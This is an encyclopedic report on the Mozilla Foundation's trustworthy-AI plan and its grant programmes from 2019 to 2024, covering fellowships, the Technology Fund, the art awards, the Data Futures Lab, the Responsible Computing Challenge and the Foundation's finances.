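# Mozilla Foundation's funding for trustworthy AI, 2019–2024

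## Mozilla's plan for trustworthy AI and its 2024 revision

The Mozilla Foundation, a US public charity founded in 2003, gives grants and fellowships and runs campaigns to support an open internet. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that makes the Firefox web browser. In 2019 the Foundation made "trustworthy AI" the main aim of its charitable work, meaning AI that respects personal agency and whose makers are accountable for the harm it causes. Over the next five years it paid researchers, engineers, activists and artists to pursue that aim. It explained the reasoning behind this funding in a white paper in 2020, a set of principles for funders in 2023 and a progress report in February 2024. Most of what follows relies on Mozilla's own account.

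### The choice of AI

In January 2016 Mozilla adopted a "movement building" strategy of putting its charitable resources into people and organisations outside Mozilla who wanted a healthier internet. According to a timeline on Mozilla's public wiki page *Foundation/AI*, a review of the first years found the strategy too broad and in need of specific, measurable direction. Staff shortlisted four goals in November 2018 and recommended one, "better machine decision making", to the board. By March 2019 they had renamed it "trustworthy AI", a term they took from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Mozilla expected to give the goal about 60 percent of its movement-building resources over the next few years.

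Mark Surman, the Foundation's executive director, wrote that Mozilla would work through a movement because its own work on AI technology was "modest". That work included Deep Speech, a speech-recognition engine, and Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings. Surman's list of first steps for 2019 included funding artists who worked on subjects like discriminatory hiring, and bringing in senior fellows to ask how European data protection law could bear on AI.

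In May 2019 staff considered four possible focuses for the work: accountability, agency, rights and open source (software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse). By August they had chosen agency and accountability. Somewhat surprisingly, they left out open source, the principle on which Mozilla built Firefox, though it returned in 2024.

### The theory of change

A theory of change explains how an organisation expects its actions to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Mozilla set out its own in *Creating Trustworthy AI*, which it released as a draft in May 2020 and in final form that December. Mozilla described the paper as closer to an action plan than to traditional research.

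In the paper, the Mozilla Foundation defines AI broadly, to include everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning, along with the people who maintain such systems. The plan focuses on consumer technology, meaning general-purpose internet products for a wide audience. These include social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices, and lending and hiring platforms. The plan therefore covers even a crude filter that rejects job applicants, but not a sophisticated weapon.

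The long-term goal in Mozilla's theory of change is that "in a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." Two principles support this goal, agency and accountability. Agency means that designers consider users' privacy, well-being and need for transparency from the start when they build AI. Accountability means that companies face consequences when their AI discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe. Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* describes agency as the proactive principle and accountability as the defensive one, needed because some harm will occur however good the design.

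The Mozilla Foundation grouped the harms it had in mind under seven headings in the executive summary:

- monopoly, because only a handful of companies can afford to build AI
- invasive collection and sharing of personal data
- bias and discrimination
- a lack of transparency, which makes it hard to hold companies to account
- industry norms that reward speed and leave assumptions unquestioned
- exploitation of hidden workers and of the environment
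- attacks by "bad actors" who exploit AI systems

Mozilla proposed action against these harms in four areas and hoped to see four outcomes in each within one to three years. The table shortens the wording of Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Theory of Change*.

| Area | Short-term outcomes |
|---|---|
| Industry norms | Best practices emerge and change how companies work. Employers seek out staff with trustworthy AI training. People whom the tech industry has shut out take part in design. Investment in trustworthy AI, and purchasing of it, grow. |
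| New technology and products | Developers gain more basic tools to build with. More products offer transparency as a feature. Entrepreneurs develop other business models and investors back them. Artists and journalists help people understand and criticise AI. |
| Consumer demand | Products appear for people whom the market had ignored. Consumers choose products on information about trustworthiness. Citizens press companies to answer for their AI. More civil society groups take up the subject. |
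| Regulation and incentives | Governments acquire the skills to regulate AI. Authorities enforce existing laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, more widely. Regulators get the data and expertise to examine consumer AI. Governments invest in trustworthy AI. |

Mozilla planned to do only part of this work itself. It chose university courses on ethics in computing, new ways of governing data, consumer guides and pressure campaigns, and policy work that prioritized Europe and Africa. The plan lists monopoly first among the harms, but oddly, none of its sixteen outcomes mentions competition law or breaking up market power.

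Mozilla bases its argument for working on four fronts at once on its own history. By its account, in the early 2000s regulators limited Microsoft's use of Windows to favour its Internet Explorer browser, open source developers created Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers switched. Mozilla infers that all four groups had to act. This is a single case, described by an organisation that benefited from it, and a browser is much cheaper to build than a large AI model.

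### From a grant to the goal

Mozilla Foundation's *2020 Collaborative Roadmap to Trustworthy AI* listed activities meant to produce some of its intended outcomes. To give developers better building blocks, it proposed asking technologists what was missing, running projects to show that shared control of data could work legally and technically, and setting up large pools of academic funding.

One such grant went to AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms. Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023) recount in *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* that the group used Mozilla's money to build TikTok Observatory, an auditing tool that tracks which content TikTok promotes or suppresses. Funding a tool like this assumes that a small team can finish it and keep it running as the app changes, and that outsiders can see enough of what TikTok shows its users to produce findings. Both assumptions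 held in this case. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, AI Forensics found that TikTok had blocked international content for all its users in Russia, and TikTok admitted this once journalists began to ask.

The later steps of the theory have less support. The next step is for the company to change its conduct, which assumes that bad publicity or a regulator can do it real harm. Alotta and colleagues report an admission but no reversal. If a company does change, its correction still has to become a norm, which assumes that rivals will copy the substance and not just the public relations. The Mozilla Foundation recognized the danger of superficial copying and called it "trust washing". Finally, better norms have to lead to technology that enriches people's lives, which assumes that new harms do not arrive faster than old ones disappear.

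### The targets for 2020

Mozilla also gave itself numbers to hit in 2020, in the form of "objectives and key results", a planning method that attaches a few measurable signs of success to each aim. The version on Mozilla's wiki is a draft of 27 March 2020, with four objectives:

- For thought leadership, publish the white paper, involve 250 people and organisations in mapping the field and commenting on the paper, and carry out 25 collaborations on concrete projects.
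- For data stewardship, meaning arrangements for holding and sharing data on behalf of the people it concerns, raise $3 million, make 10 awards or fellowships, and engage four "networks of practice".
- For consumer power, reach 3 million page views, gain 75,000 subscribers through sources aimed at people aged 18 to 35, and persuade 25,000 people to share stories or browsing data as evidence of how AI works.
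- For movement building, work with 30 percent more partners on shared approaches, hear from 75 percent of partners that their issues and internet health had drawn closer, and form four new partnerships in the Global South with similar results.

These targets measure money, contacts and attention, so Mozilla could have hit every one of them without any company changing an AI product. Meeting them would show that Mozilla was active and well connected, but not whether the theory was right. That limitation is probably unavoidable in the first year of a long plan. None of the four objectives was about regulation, either.

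### Rules for choosing grants

By November 2023, Mozilla had been making grants under the plan for more than four years, and Alotta and colleagues drew on that experience to write ten principles for other funders. Among other things, they advise funders to start from their own values, assume that AI affects whatever social justice issue they already support, pay attention to places outside Silicon Valley, and treat the people whom AI affects as experts on it. They also advise funders to remember that human choices shape AI, pool knowledge and money with other funders, and think in terms of five or ten years.

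The remaining three would change the design of grants. The first is that the building blocks of AI should be open source. Funders can encourage or require grantees to release their tools under open licences, and Mozilla looks for a commitment to openness in everything the Foundation funds. At least one grantee, the Māori radio station Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, is an exception. It holds a large collection of Māori-language recordings and lets others use it only for projects that benefit the Māori people, a restriction that a standard open source licence would not allow. Alotta and colleagues present the case as a reason to widen the meaning of "open" so that it protects communities as well as users.

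Another of these rules is that a funder in a young field should accept that many projects will fail, because a failed project can still leave behind lessons or reusable code. TikTok Observatory is their example of a risk that paid off, since nobody knew in advance what the tool would be for. But all ten of the projects and partnerships they use as examples are successes or works in progress, so the reader never sees a failure or learns how Mozilla would tell a useful one from a poor choice of grantee.

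Flexible support, the last of the ten, pays for an organisation's general running costs rather than a single project. Alotta and colleagues argue that money for "splashy new projects" is often plentiful, while long-term staff, security and the repair of old code lack funding. This affects whether a grant achieves its goal, because an auditing tool that nobody maintains stops producing findings.

### The 2024 report

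The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the field Mozilla had chosen to work in. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) revisited the four areas and listed progress and unfinished work in each. It did not score the sixteen outcomes individually or return to the 2020 targets, so its examples cannot serve as a measure of progress.

On norms, Mozilla's 2024 revision cited Mozilla fellows who had won international recognition for work on auditing, new university courses, and independent research groups such as the one Timnit Gebru founded after Google fired her. It also acknowledged that the industry still had no settled guidelines and that Google and Meta had cut spending on diversity in 2023. On products, it cited a wave of openly released language models and Mozilla's own llamafile, which packs a model into one file that runs on a laptop, though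 none of this had reached the mainstream.

The plan's record with consumers is mixed. Mozilla's campaigns had mobilised more than 500,000 people since 2021, and Surman and colleagues credit them with real changes. The workplace chat service Slack introduced a blocking feature after one campaign, and YouTube announced data access for civil society researchers after another. The timing is consistent with that claim but does not show how much the campaigns contributed. The 2020 plan had expected consumers to choose trustworthy products "when available", but most casual users of AI were not asking whether it deserved their trust, and those who did ask had few alternatives.

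On policy, Surman and colleagues say that Mozilla and its allies successfully pushed for more transparency and for binding rules on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in the EU's AI Act. Many groups lobbied on that law, and the report gives no way to isolate Mozilla's influence. Surman and colleagues also concede that AI and its harms were moving much faster than regulation.

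Surman and colleagues acknowledged that AI had taken a "radical swing" towards closed technology. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and sold access to models that stayed on their own machines. Large technology firms had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which Surman and colleagues saw as a way to control the field and strengthen their cloud computing businesses. So the first harm on the 2020 list had grown worse while the plan was running. It would be unfair to blame the grants for that, because they were small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Surman and colleagues put the price of an advanced chip at up to $30,000 and the number needed to train a model like GPT-4 in the thousands. At that price, 3,000 chips would cost $90 million, several times the roughly $20 million a year that Mozilla was putting into its AI grants and campaigns.

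Mozilla's 2024 revision moved open source and competition to the centre of the plan. It kept agency and accountability as the aims, with openness and wide market access as "key ingredients" for reaching them. Openness helps accountability because researchers and regulators can examine an open model without its maker's permission. It also helps agency because small companies can build on the model, which gives users more competing products to choose from.

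Surman and colleagues considered openness insufficient. They wrote that companies can capture open source for their own ends and that developers had not yet agreed on what "open source AI" means. They cited the French company Mistral, which released a model in September 2023 without content filters. Researchers soon found that the model would give instructions for making bombs, and Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever builds applications on it.

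### Omissions and criticism

The 2020 plan excludes government surveillance, police use of facial recognition and automated weapons. The Mozilla Foundation explained that other organisations already worked on these issues, and that technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, so work on consumer products might influence government use. It also acknowledged that many of its examples came from the EU and the US. The plan lists exploited workers and environmental damage among the harms, but the foundation did not explain why none of the sixteen outcomes includes them.

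The 2020 plan covers safety only briefly. It lists safety among its guiding principles, and the harm it describes under that name is attacks by people who exploit AI systems. None of its short-term outcomes mentions safety. Neither the seven harms nor the sixteen outcomes include the possibility that a capable system might act against its makers' intentions, a central worry in AI safety research.

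The 2024 report discusses catastrophic risk mainly as a concern that competes with present harms for attention. Surman and colleagues call themselves "AI realists", between unbridled optimists and people who fear extinction. They accuse makers of closed models of citing "hypothetical catastrophic threats" while neglecting bias and discrimination. They also say that dealing openly with today's problems will reduce catastrophic risks. Outside scrutiny could plausibly help, but they do not explain how work on bias or market access would prevent a catastrophe.

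Little criticism of the plan has been published, and most of it survives only in Mozilla's summary. Polish digital rights groups, US civil rights activists, machine learning experts, European policymakers and others commented on the May 2020 draft. In response, Mozilla sharpened its definitions of AI and consumer technology, gave racial justice more prominence and added a wider range of viewpoints. In McKinsey's interview *Mozilla’s Mark Surman*, David DeLallo raised the objection that a company that is transparent about its AI may give away its competitive advantage. Surman replied that trust and profit do not conflict, citing Volvo, which built its reputation on safe cars. The comparison only partly supports Mozilla's case, because putting seat belts in every car took laws as well as Volvo's reputation.

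The objection to open models, that anyone can misuse a model that anyone can download, is harder to answer. Some AI companies use it to argue for limits on who may build or obtain the most powerful systems. Surman and colleagues reply that people can misuse closed models too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Their reading list contains evidence for both sides. One study shows how cheaply a user can strip the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2, and another shows that the same can be done to GPT-4, which is closed. But OpenAI can close the loophole or cut off the user, while Meta cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The report does not address this difference.

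## The fellowships and grant programs

Mozilla put its plan into practice through five programs: fellowships for individuals, and awards for software, art, data stewardship and university teaching. Three of them are older than the plan, so the plan partly describes work that Mozilla was already funding. Mozilla launched the Open Web Fellowship in 2015, the awards for art in 2017 and the awards for teaching in 2018.

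A single team had run both the fellowships and the awards since 2017. According to *External Impact of F&A* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), published by Mozilla, staff were supposed to offer fellowships to people breaking new ground and awards to teams or institutions that were already doing the work but lacked recognition.

### Fellowships

A hosted fellow works inside another organisation, such as a civil liberties group that needs technical help. The Ford Foundation was the first funder of the Open Web Fellows, who worked this way. Mozilla placed Paola Villareal, a self-taught systems engineer, with the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston. The group held data on policing but had no way to show it visually in court, and Villareal turned it into a map of arrests. Another 2015 fellow, Tim Sammut, went to Amnesty International, which later created a technology division. Byrd and Rankin count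 that division as a result of the fellowship. By this measure, a placement succeeds if the host keeps working on technology after the fellow leaves. Byrd and Rankin also say that the Ford Foundation copied the model for its own fellowship.

Mozilla also supported people with their own projects. Richard Whitt, a 2021 fellow, founded GLIAnet, a project to build web services around intermediaries with a duty to act in the user's interest. Other fellows drew attention to harms outside the US and Europe. In 2022 Mozilla highlighted press coverage of Tarcizio Silva's work on algorithmic racism in Brazil and Odanga Madung's work on the danger large platforms posed to Kenya's elections.

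The Tech and Society fellowships had less to do with the consumer products at the centre of the 2020 plan. One fellow, Amarela, studied the growth of surveillance in Brazil and trained activists to protect themselves. According to Mozilla's *Sustaining* (2024), Amarela replaced much of the usual "digital security" training with "digital care", which feminist and LGBT groups could build into their everyday routines. Mozilla later decided to merge these and its other fellowships into a single program.

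One staff member told Byrd and Rankin that Mozilla had put $10 million into 200 fellowships over five years, an average of $50,000 each. The total includes fellows in older fields such as open science, so the average is only a rough guide to what a fellow working on AI received.

Mozilla also appointed senior fellows in trustworthy AI. One of them, Bogdana Rakova, explored computational contracts, which software can read and carry out, as a new way for people to deal with consumer technology companies. Deborah Raji, a fellow and a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led the Open Source Audit Tooling project, which supported people who audit AI systems. Algorithmic auditors examine automated systems, often from outside, for bias, error or hidden behaviour. Mozilla's broad definition of an audit tool included test datasets, software for collecting data from users, and documentation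 templates.

The fellowships and the awards were closely connected. Raji helped select the first winners of the Mozilla Technology Fund and then, with another fellow, Abeba Birhane, helped Mozilla identify auditing tools as the theme of the next round. Mozilla expected the winners of that round to contribute to Raji's project. Involving fellows in these ways gave Mozilla expert advice on a young field, but it also gave a few fellows a lot of influence over which kinds of projects could get money.

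### Mozilla Technology Fund

The Mozilla Technology Fund pays for open source software. It opened on 7 October 2021 with a pool of $300,000 and offered up to $50,000 per project (Mozilla, 2021). People could apply from any country, with or without an institutional affiliation. Winners had 12 months to complete their projects and worked as a cohort with access to Mozilla's fellows and staff. Mozilla kept the $50,000 limit in later rounds and changed the theme each year. It opened each call in the autumn before the cohort's year, which is probably why it later gave 2022 as the year the fund began.

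| Cohort | Theme | Call opened | Winners announced | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bias and transparency in AI | 7 October 2021 | Early 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | Auditing tools for AI systems | 6 September 2022 | 3 March 2023 | 8 |
| 2024 | AI and environmental justice | 7 September 2023 | 5 February 2024 | 10 |

The first two rounds served two areas of the 2020 plan, new technology and regulation, by giving developers basic tools and producing evidence that regulators could use. Mehan Jayasuriya, a senior program officer, ran the fund. As Jayasuriya explains in *2022 Funding Theme*, Mozilla started with bias and transparency because its earlier grants and fellowships had already given it a network of experts on the subject. The four judges also came from that network, and although they all knew the field, none was independent of Mozilla. Mozilla lists them as two of its own researchers,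 Raji, and the artist Johann Diedrick, who had won one of its art awards.

One of the 2022 winners, Fair EVA in South Africa, worked on voice biometrics, which identifies people by how they speak. Such a system may recognise some groups of speakers less reliably than others and lock them out of a service. Mozilla paid Fair EVA to build an open source library and dataset that developers could use to test their own models for this bias. The same cohort included TikTok Observatory and Tomo Kihara, who received an award for TheirTube, which shows how YouTube's recommendations differ between people with different interests. Kihara instead completed TheirTok, which looked at TikTok.

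Mozilla (2022) asked for auditing tools in its second round. Outside auditors usually cannot get a company's data, and several winners tackled this problem. Gigbox collects data from gig workers to investigate the algorithms of companies like Uber and DoorDash. Another project gathered tenant screening reports and the experiences of people landlords had turned down to work out how screening services judge applicants. CrossOver, from the Finnish group Check First, uses devices in volunteers' homes to imitate ordinary users of sites like YouTube and Google News and record what the sites recommend. It then compares these records with data the platforms provide. Mozilla (2023) funded 14 more of these devices in seven French-speaking countries.

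The group behind TikTok Observatory, originally called Tracking Exposed and later AI Forensics, had a part in three of the fund's first thirteen awards. In 2023 it received money to clean up, test and document tools it had already released, because other researchers found the code hard to use. Mozilla's principles for funders recommend paying for this kind of maintenance. Funding the same group again also left fewer awards for newcomers.

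For the 2024 cohort, Mozilla normally wanted a working prototype, a community of contributors and some users, but it relaxed this for experienced teams because the field was young. It required an open source licence and excluded pure policy or research projects. A committee of experts chose the winners, who had to join a monthly call and could consult Mozilla fellows as mentors. Mozilla said it especially wanted applicants from the Global South, but it held the calls in English during US Pacific hours, when it is already evening in Kenya. It offered to consider interpreters case by case.

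Mozilla (2024) chose ten projects, so if it kept to the $300,000 it had advertised, the average award was $30,000. Two of the ten, CodeCarbon and Zeus, measure how much energy computing uses, and Zeus also reduces the energy that AI models consume. Most of the others use AI to study something else. Amazon Mining Watch, for instance, searches satellite images for gold mines that threaten forests and Indigenous communities. Mozilla therefore funded some work on the environmental damage that the plan's outcomes had left out, but most of the awards went to useful applications of AI. Those may well be good grants, but they do little to make consumer AI developers more accountable.

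### Creative Media Awards

The Creative Media Awards paid for art that helps the public understand and criticise AI, one of the outcomes in the 2020 plan. Mozilla ran them as part of the NetGain Partnership, its collaboration with the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. In June 2018 Mozilla offered two awards of $50,000 and five of $25,000 for work on AI, each including $2,500 for travel to its festival, MozFest. Applicants needed only a concept or a prototype, but the finished work had to be free, online, suitable for non-experts and respectful of users' privacy. A committee of Mozilla staff, current and former fellows and outside experts scored the applications, then met to discuss them.

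Noah Levenson won one of the $50,000 awards for "Stealing Ur Feelings", as announced in Mozilla's *Keeping AI Accountable with Science Fiction, Documentaries, and Doodles (Plus $225,000)* (2018). The resulting six-minute film runs in a web browser. According to It's Nice That's *Noah Levenson’s interactive film shows the broken promises of facial emotional recognition* (2019), software analyses the viewer's face as clips of dogs or Kanye West play, and scores each reaction as positive or negative. From these scores it infers which people the viewer might see on a dating app, what news they might get, and whether they seem to have a racial bias. It also makes mock estimates of their income and IQ.

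At the end, the viewer can smile to open a Mozilla petition asking Snapchat to disclose whether it already uses emotion recognition. The petition is more cautious than the film's title. Levenson shows that the technique is easy to deploy and that large companies have patented uses for it, but a patent does not prove that a company uses the idea in its app. The film is clever public education because viewers experience the problem instead of reading about it. Mozilla's campaign staff then built a wider campaign on facial recognition around the film.

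In September 2019 Mozilla awarded a total of $200,000 to eight more projects on AI, media and truth. Mozilla's *Examining AI's Effect on Media and Truth* describes them. "An Interview with ALEX" puts the user through a job interview with an automated manager in a future of total surveillance. "In Event of Moon Disaster" mixes real coverage of the 1969 moon landing with deepfakes (convincing fake media made with AI) to show how hard it is to tell them apart. It later won a special jury award for creative technology at IDFA DocLab, a competition for digital documentary.

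Mozilla reserved the next round, in 2020, for Black artists. The call, which Voice's *Supporting Black Artists Who Are Examining AI* reproduced, offered $10,000 to $30,000 per project and $245,000 overall, though Mozilla later gave the total as $260,000. Ten artists, technologists and activists picked eight winners. One of them, Diedrick, who later became a Technology Fund judge, made "Dark Matters", a three-dimensional picture of the speech datasets that companies use to train voice assistants, with empty space where Black speech is missing. Another winner, Melalogic, had a project closer to product development than to art. It planned an app for Black people's skin health and a public dataset of skin conditions that dermatology researchers could use.

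Mozilla ran the 2021 call, about data and who controls it, with its Data Futures Lab (Mozilla, 2021). Twelve judges chose ten winners, and Mozilla announced them in March 2022 with $258,300 in funding (Mozilla, 2022). One was Solar Protocol, a network of solar-powered web servers that sends each visitor to whichever server is getting the most sun. In another, "Fix the Code", teenagers design a social media platform and decide what personal data it will collect.

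A further round in March 2023 covered responsible design. Its eleven winners included DataVille, a video game about the workers in the Global South who clean and label data for AI. The plan's outcomes had also left out these workers, so the grants went further than the plan in this respect. By then Mozilla was funding more artists with smaller awards, and the largest was $30,000, down from $50,000 in 2018 (Mozilla, 2023).

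### Data Futures Lab

Mozilla announced the Data Futures Lab in autumn 2020 and officially opened it in March 2021 to fund alternatives to the usual form of data stewardship, in which a company collects people's data and decides what to do with it. The lab belonged to the part of the plan about new technology and business models. Siegel Family Endowment, a US foundation, and the philanthropic organisation Luminate shared the cost with Mozilla.

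The Lab had two kinds of grant. Its Prototype Fund paid groups up to $100,000 to try out a new way of governing data. For the 2023 cohort, which had a pool of $400,000, a committee reviewed the applications and Mozilla chose from the best. Mozilla's *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced datasets for the public good* (2023) reports 105 applications from 31 countries for five places. Winners also got mentoring, help with publicity, and training in data ethics.

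The Infrastructure Fund paid for open source tools that other people could reuse. The 2023 call offered projects up to $10,000 at the idea stage, $25,000 during development and $50,000 once in use, according to Mozilla's *Data Futures Lab*. Mozilla received more than 250 applications and announced five winners in March 2024, according to its *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024).

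The first three grants totaled $300,000 and went to Signalboost, a secure messaging service for activists; Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit; and Worker Info Exchange, which helps drivers for companies like Uber obtain the data those companies hold on them. By June 2021, according to Mozilla, Worker Info Exchange had won two court cases in the Netherlands. In one, the court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers its algorithms had wrongly dismissed. In the other, the court confirmed that the group could request data on drivers' behalf. The rulings came within months of the grant, so Mozilla's money probably had little to do with them, but they suggest that Mozilla had picked a capable group.

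The Drivers Cooperative, a 2022 grantee in New York, is a ride-hailing company whose drivers own it and share its profits. Its experience complicated the Lab's assumptions. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024) recounts that co-founder Erik Forman found drivers wanted a stable income and did not care much about owning their data. Data still mattered because ride-hailing companies use it to set pay, so the cooperative piloted an algorithm that guaranteed drivers at least $30 an hour before expenses. Control over data is perhaps more useful as a way for people to get something else they need than as a goal in itself.

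#### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, used 300 hours of spoken Māori to build language tools, including one that turns speech into text, with the help of open source software such as Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The recordings include the stories of Māori elders, and Te Hiku wanted to keep control of them. It did not want to put them on a site like YouTube, where a technology company might use them to train its own AI. Instead, it built its own platform and wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga licence, whose name refers to guardianship.

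Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, a company that wants to use Te Hiku's recordings to add Māori to its voice assistant must ask first. Under a permissive open licence, it could download them, train a model and sell the result, perhaps owing Te Hiku only a credit. Te Hiku considers whether the company's intentions fit Māori values and *tikanga* (customs and protocols). If it agrees, it remains the guardian of the data, and the company's use is still restricted. Papa Reo's *Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's speech tools, extends this protection to models derived from the data and to tools built from those models. Anything made with the data must benefit the Māori people, and Mozilla says that profits go back into the communities the data came from.

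The argument for these restrictions is that open access favours people who already have money and computers. In the *Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media accepts that public tools and data are important but says that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from them. By simply opening everything, the station writes, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world." This is a serious challenge to Mozilla's usual view of openness. The argument is also a little awkward for Te Hiku, which has itself benefited from open source software, although software that its makers chose to share is different from a family's stories about its grandparents.

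The licence has practical weaknesses. Te Hiku calls it a work in progress that will change as the station sees fit, so outside users can't be sure what they will be allowed to do later. Enforcement is a bigger problem, and the licence works best with people who are willing to ask permission. If a company trained a model on the recordings without asking, Te Hiku would first have to discover it, which is difficult from outside, and then find the money to pursue it.

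Mozilla lists a 2022 infrastructure grant to complete the licence's documentation so that other Indigenous communities could write their own versions. It did not fund the creation of the licence itself. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku credits Mozilla mainly with publicity, and believes that many people would not otherwise have heard the station's story. According to Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. In 2024 Mozilla's Lab also funded researchers at the University of Pretoria to design another data licence for cases where standard Creative Commons terms can enable exploitation.

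### Responsible Computing Challenge

Mozilla launched this program in 2018 as the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, to get ethics into undergraduate computing courses. Its partners were the Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and together they pledged up to $3.5 million. The program supports the industry norms area of the 2020 plan, on the theory that graduates who learned to think about harm will change the companies that hire them. A Mozilla program officer ran it with Kathy Pham, a fellow who had helped found the United States Digital Service.

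Seventeen proposals won in the first phase, which lasted until July 2020. At the University at Buffalo, Atri Rudra and Matthew Hertz spread ethics over a whole degree. Students began with a seminar on how the internet works, then studied responsible algorithm design in the second year, the ethics of machine learning in the third and ethical thinking in the fourth. Augustin Chaintreau at Columbia University added ethics to existing computer science courses. More than 30 computer scientists worked on a guide, the Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook, which Inside Philanthropy's *Mozilla Foundation* describes as funded through the challenge.

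By 2023 Mozilla had shortened the name to the Responsible Computing Challenge and found more funders, including the Mellon Foundation and USAID, the US government's aid agency. That year it awarded $2.7 million to 15 universities in the US (11 of them historically Black institutions), 10 in India and 8 in Kenya. Four judges chose the American awards, which Mozilla (2023) put at $2,225,000, or about $148,000 per university. That leaves roughly $475,000 for the 18 universities in India and Kenya, or about $26,000 each. Lower costs explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

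Mozilla reports that it reached about 5,000 students in 2023 and has more than 33 faculty partners. It announced the American awards only on 30 October that year, so the student count probably includes little of the teaching they paid for. The count also can't test the theory behind the program, since a new graduate rarely decides what a company builds. To find out whether the courses changed anything, Mozilla would have to track what some of these students do in their jobs.

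## Spending, investments and the annual reports

For each year, Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* links to an annual report called State of Mozilla, a set of audited accounts, and Form 990, the return that US charities file with the tax authority. State of Mozilla and the audited accounts cover the Foundation and all the companies it owns. Form 990 covers the Foundation alone, so it is the better guide to what the grants and campaigns cost.

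In 2023 all the Mozilla organisations together spent $496.7 million before tax, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. The Foundation itself spent $39.8 million, or 8 percent of that. Donors gave Mozilla as a whole $16.5 million that year, of which the Foundation received $7.8 million. Most of the rest probably went to Thunderbird, an email program that belongs to a separate subsidiary and depends heavily on donations.

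Form 990 can also include pay that is not part of the Foundation's expenses. The 2023 return lists $6.2 million for Mitchell Baker, the Foundation's chair, but a related company paid it.

ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, a database of charity returns, gives these figures for the Foundation, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Program revenue | Investment income | Total revenue | Expenses |
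|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11.7 | 15.9 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 21.9 |
| 2020 | 9.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 20.2 | 0.5 | 30.7 | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 30.3 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 19.3 | 37.6 | 64.7 | 39.8 |
| 2024 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 41.2 |

The Foundation's expenses over the six years total about $174.7 million. It spent no more than this on its own operations, and its AI expenses must be lower, because the total also includes fundraising, accounting and work on other subjects. The total excludes money the Foundation invested, because buying shares in a company is not an expense.

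The Foundation took in more than it spent every year until 2024. Its net assets grew from $43.8 million at the end of 2018 to $117.5 million at the end of 2024 so, judging by net assets alone, it could have afforded to give away more.

### Program spending and grants

The Foundation reports its program spending under three headings. "Leadership development" covers the fellowships and awards. "Movement building" covers campaigns, a buyer's guide to privacy in connected products, and Common Voice. "Agenda setting" covers research and publications. The 2021 amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), and the 2022 amounts come from Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation*, which reproduces the descriptions in the next return.

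| Heading | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership development | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Movement building | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Agenda setting | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| All programs | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Share of the Foundation's expenses | 73% | 73% |

In 2021 the Foundation spent $11.1 million on leadership development, including $4.4 million in grants. Those grants made up about 39 percent of leadership development spending and about 19 percent of the Foundation's total spending. The other $6.7 million paid for running the programs, such as staff and events. Some of this still went to fellows, so the grants figure slightly understates what Mozilla gave to individuals. The 2020 return, for instance, lists a "Fellow in Residence" among the best-paid employees, with pay of $112,237.

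The "leadership development" heading is also a poor measure of AI spending. The Mozilla Foundation spent $12.6 million under it in 2016, three years before choosing AI as its main aim, which was more than it spent in 2021. Only $2.2 million of the 2016 total went to grants, and that amount had doubled by 2021.

Grants across all Mozilla organisations totalled $5.3 million in 2020, $5.4 million in both 2021 and 2022, and $6.4 million in 2023, according to the audited accounts. Nearly all of the 2023 money came from the Foundation. Intellispect, which republishes charity returns, shows that the Foundation gave $3.8 million to US organisations, $0.1 million to individuals in the US and $2.1 million to recipients abroad.

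Some databases give much lower totals. Grantable reports that the Foundation's giving fell by 81 percent in 2024, to $712,000. But its 2023 total matches the grants to US organisations alone, so it leaves out more than a third of what the Foundation gave that year. Giving probably did fall in 2024, when Mozilla paused its grantmaking, but Grantable's figure can't show by how much.

None of these documents gives a total for each program. The closest figures are in a note in the audited accounts on restricted money, which Mozilla may use only for the purpose the donor stated. The table shows how much of it Mozilla used for five programs, in millions of dollars. The 2021 column comes from the Mozilla Foundation's accounts for that year.

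| Program | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Computing Challenge | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Common Voice | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Data Futures Lab | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Open Web Fellowships | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tech and Society Fellowships | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These amounts exclude any money Mozilla added from its own funds. The note does not list the Mozilla Technology Fund or the Creative Media Awards, which suggests that Mozilla paid for them mostly out of its general income.

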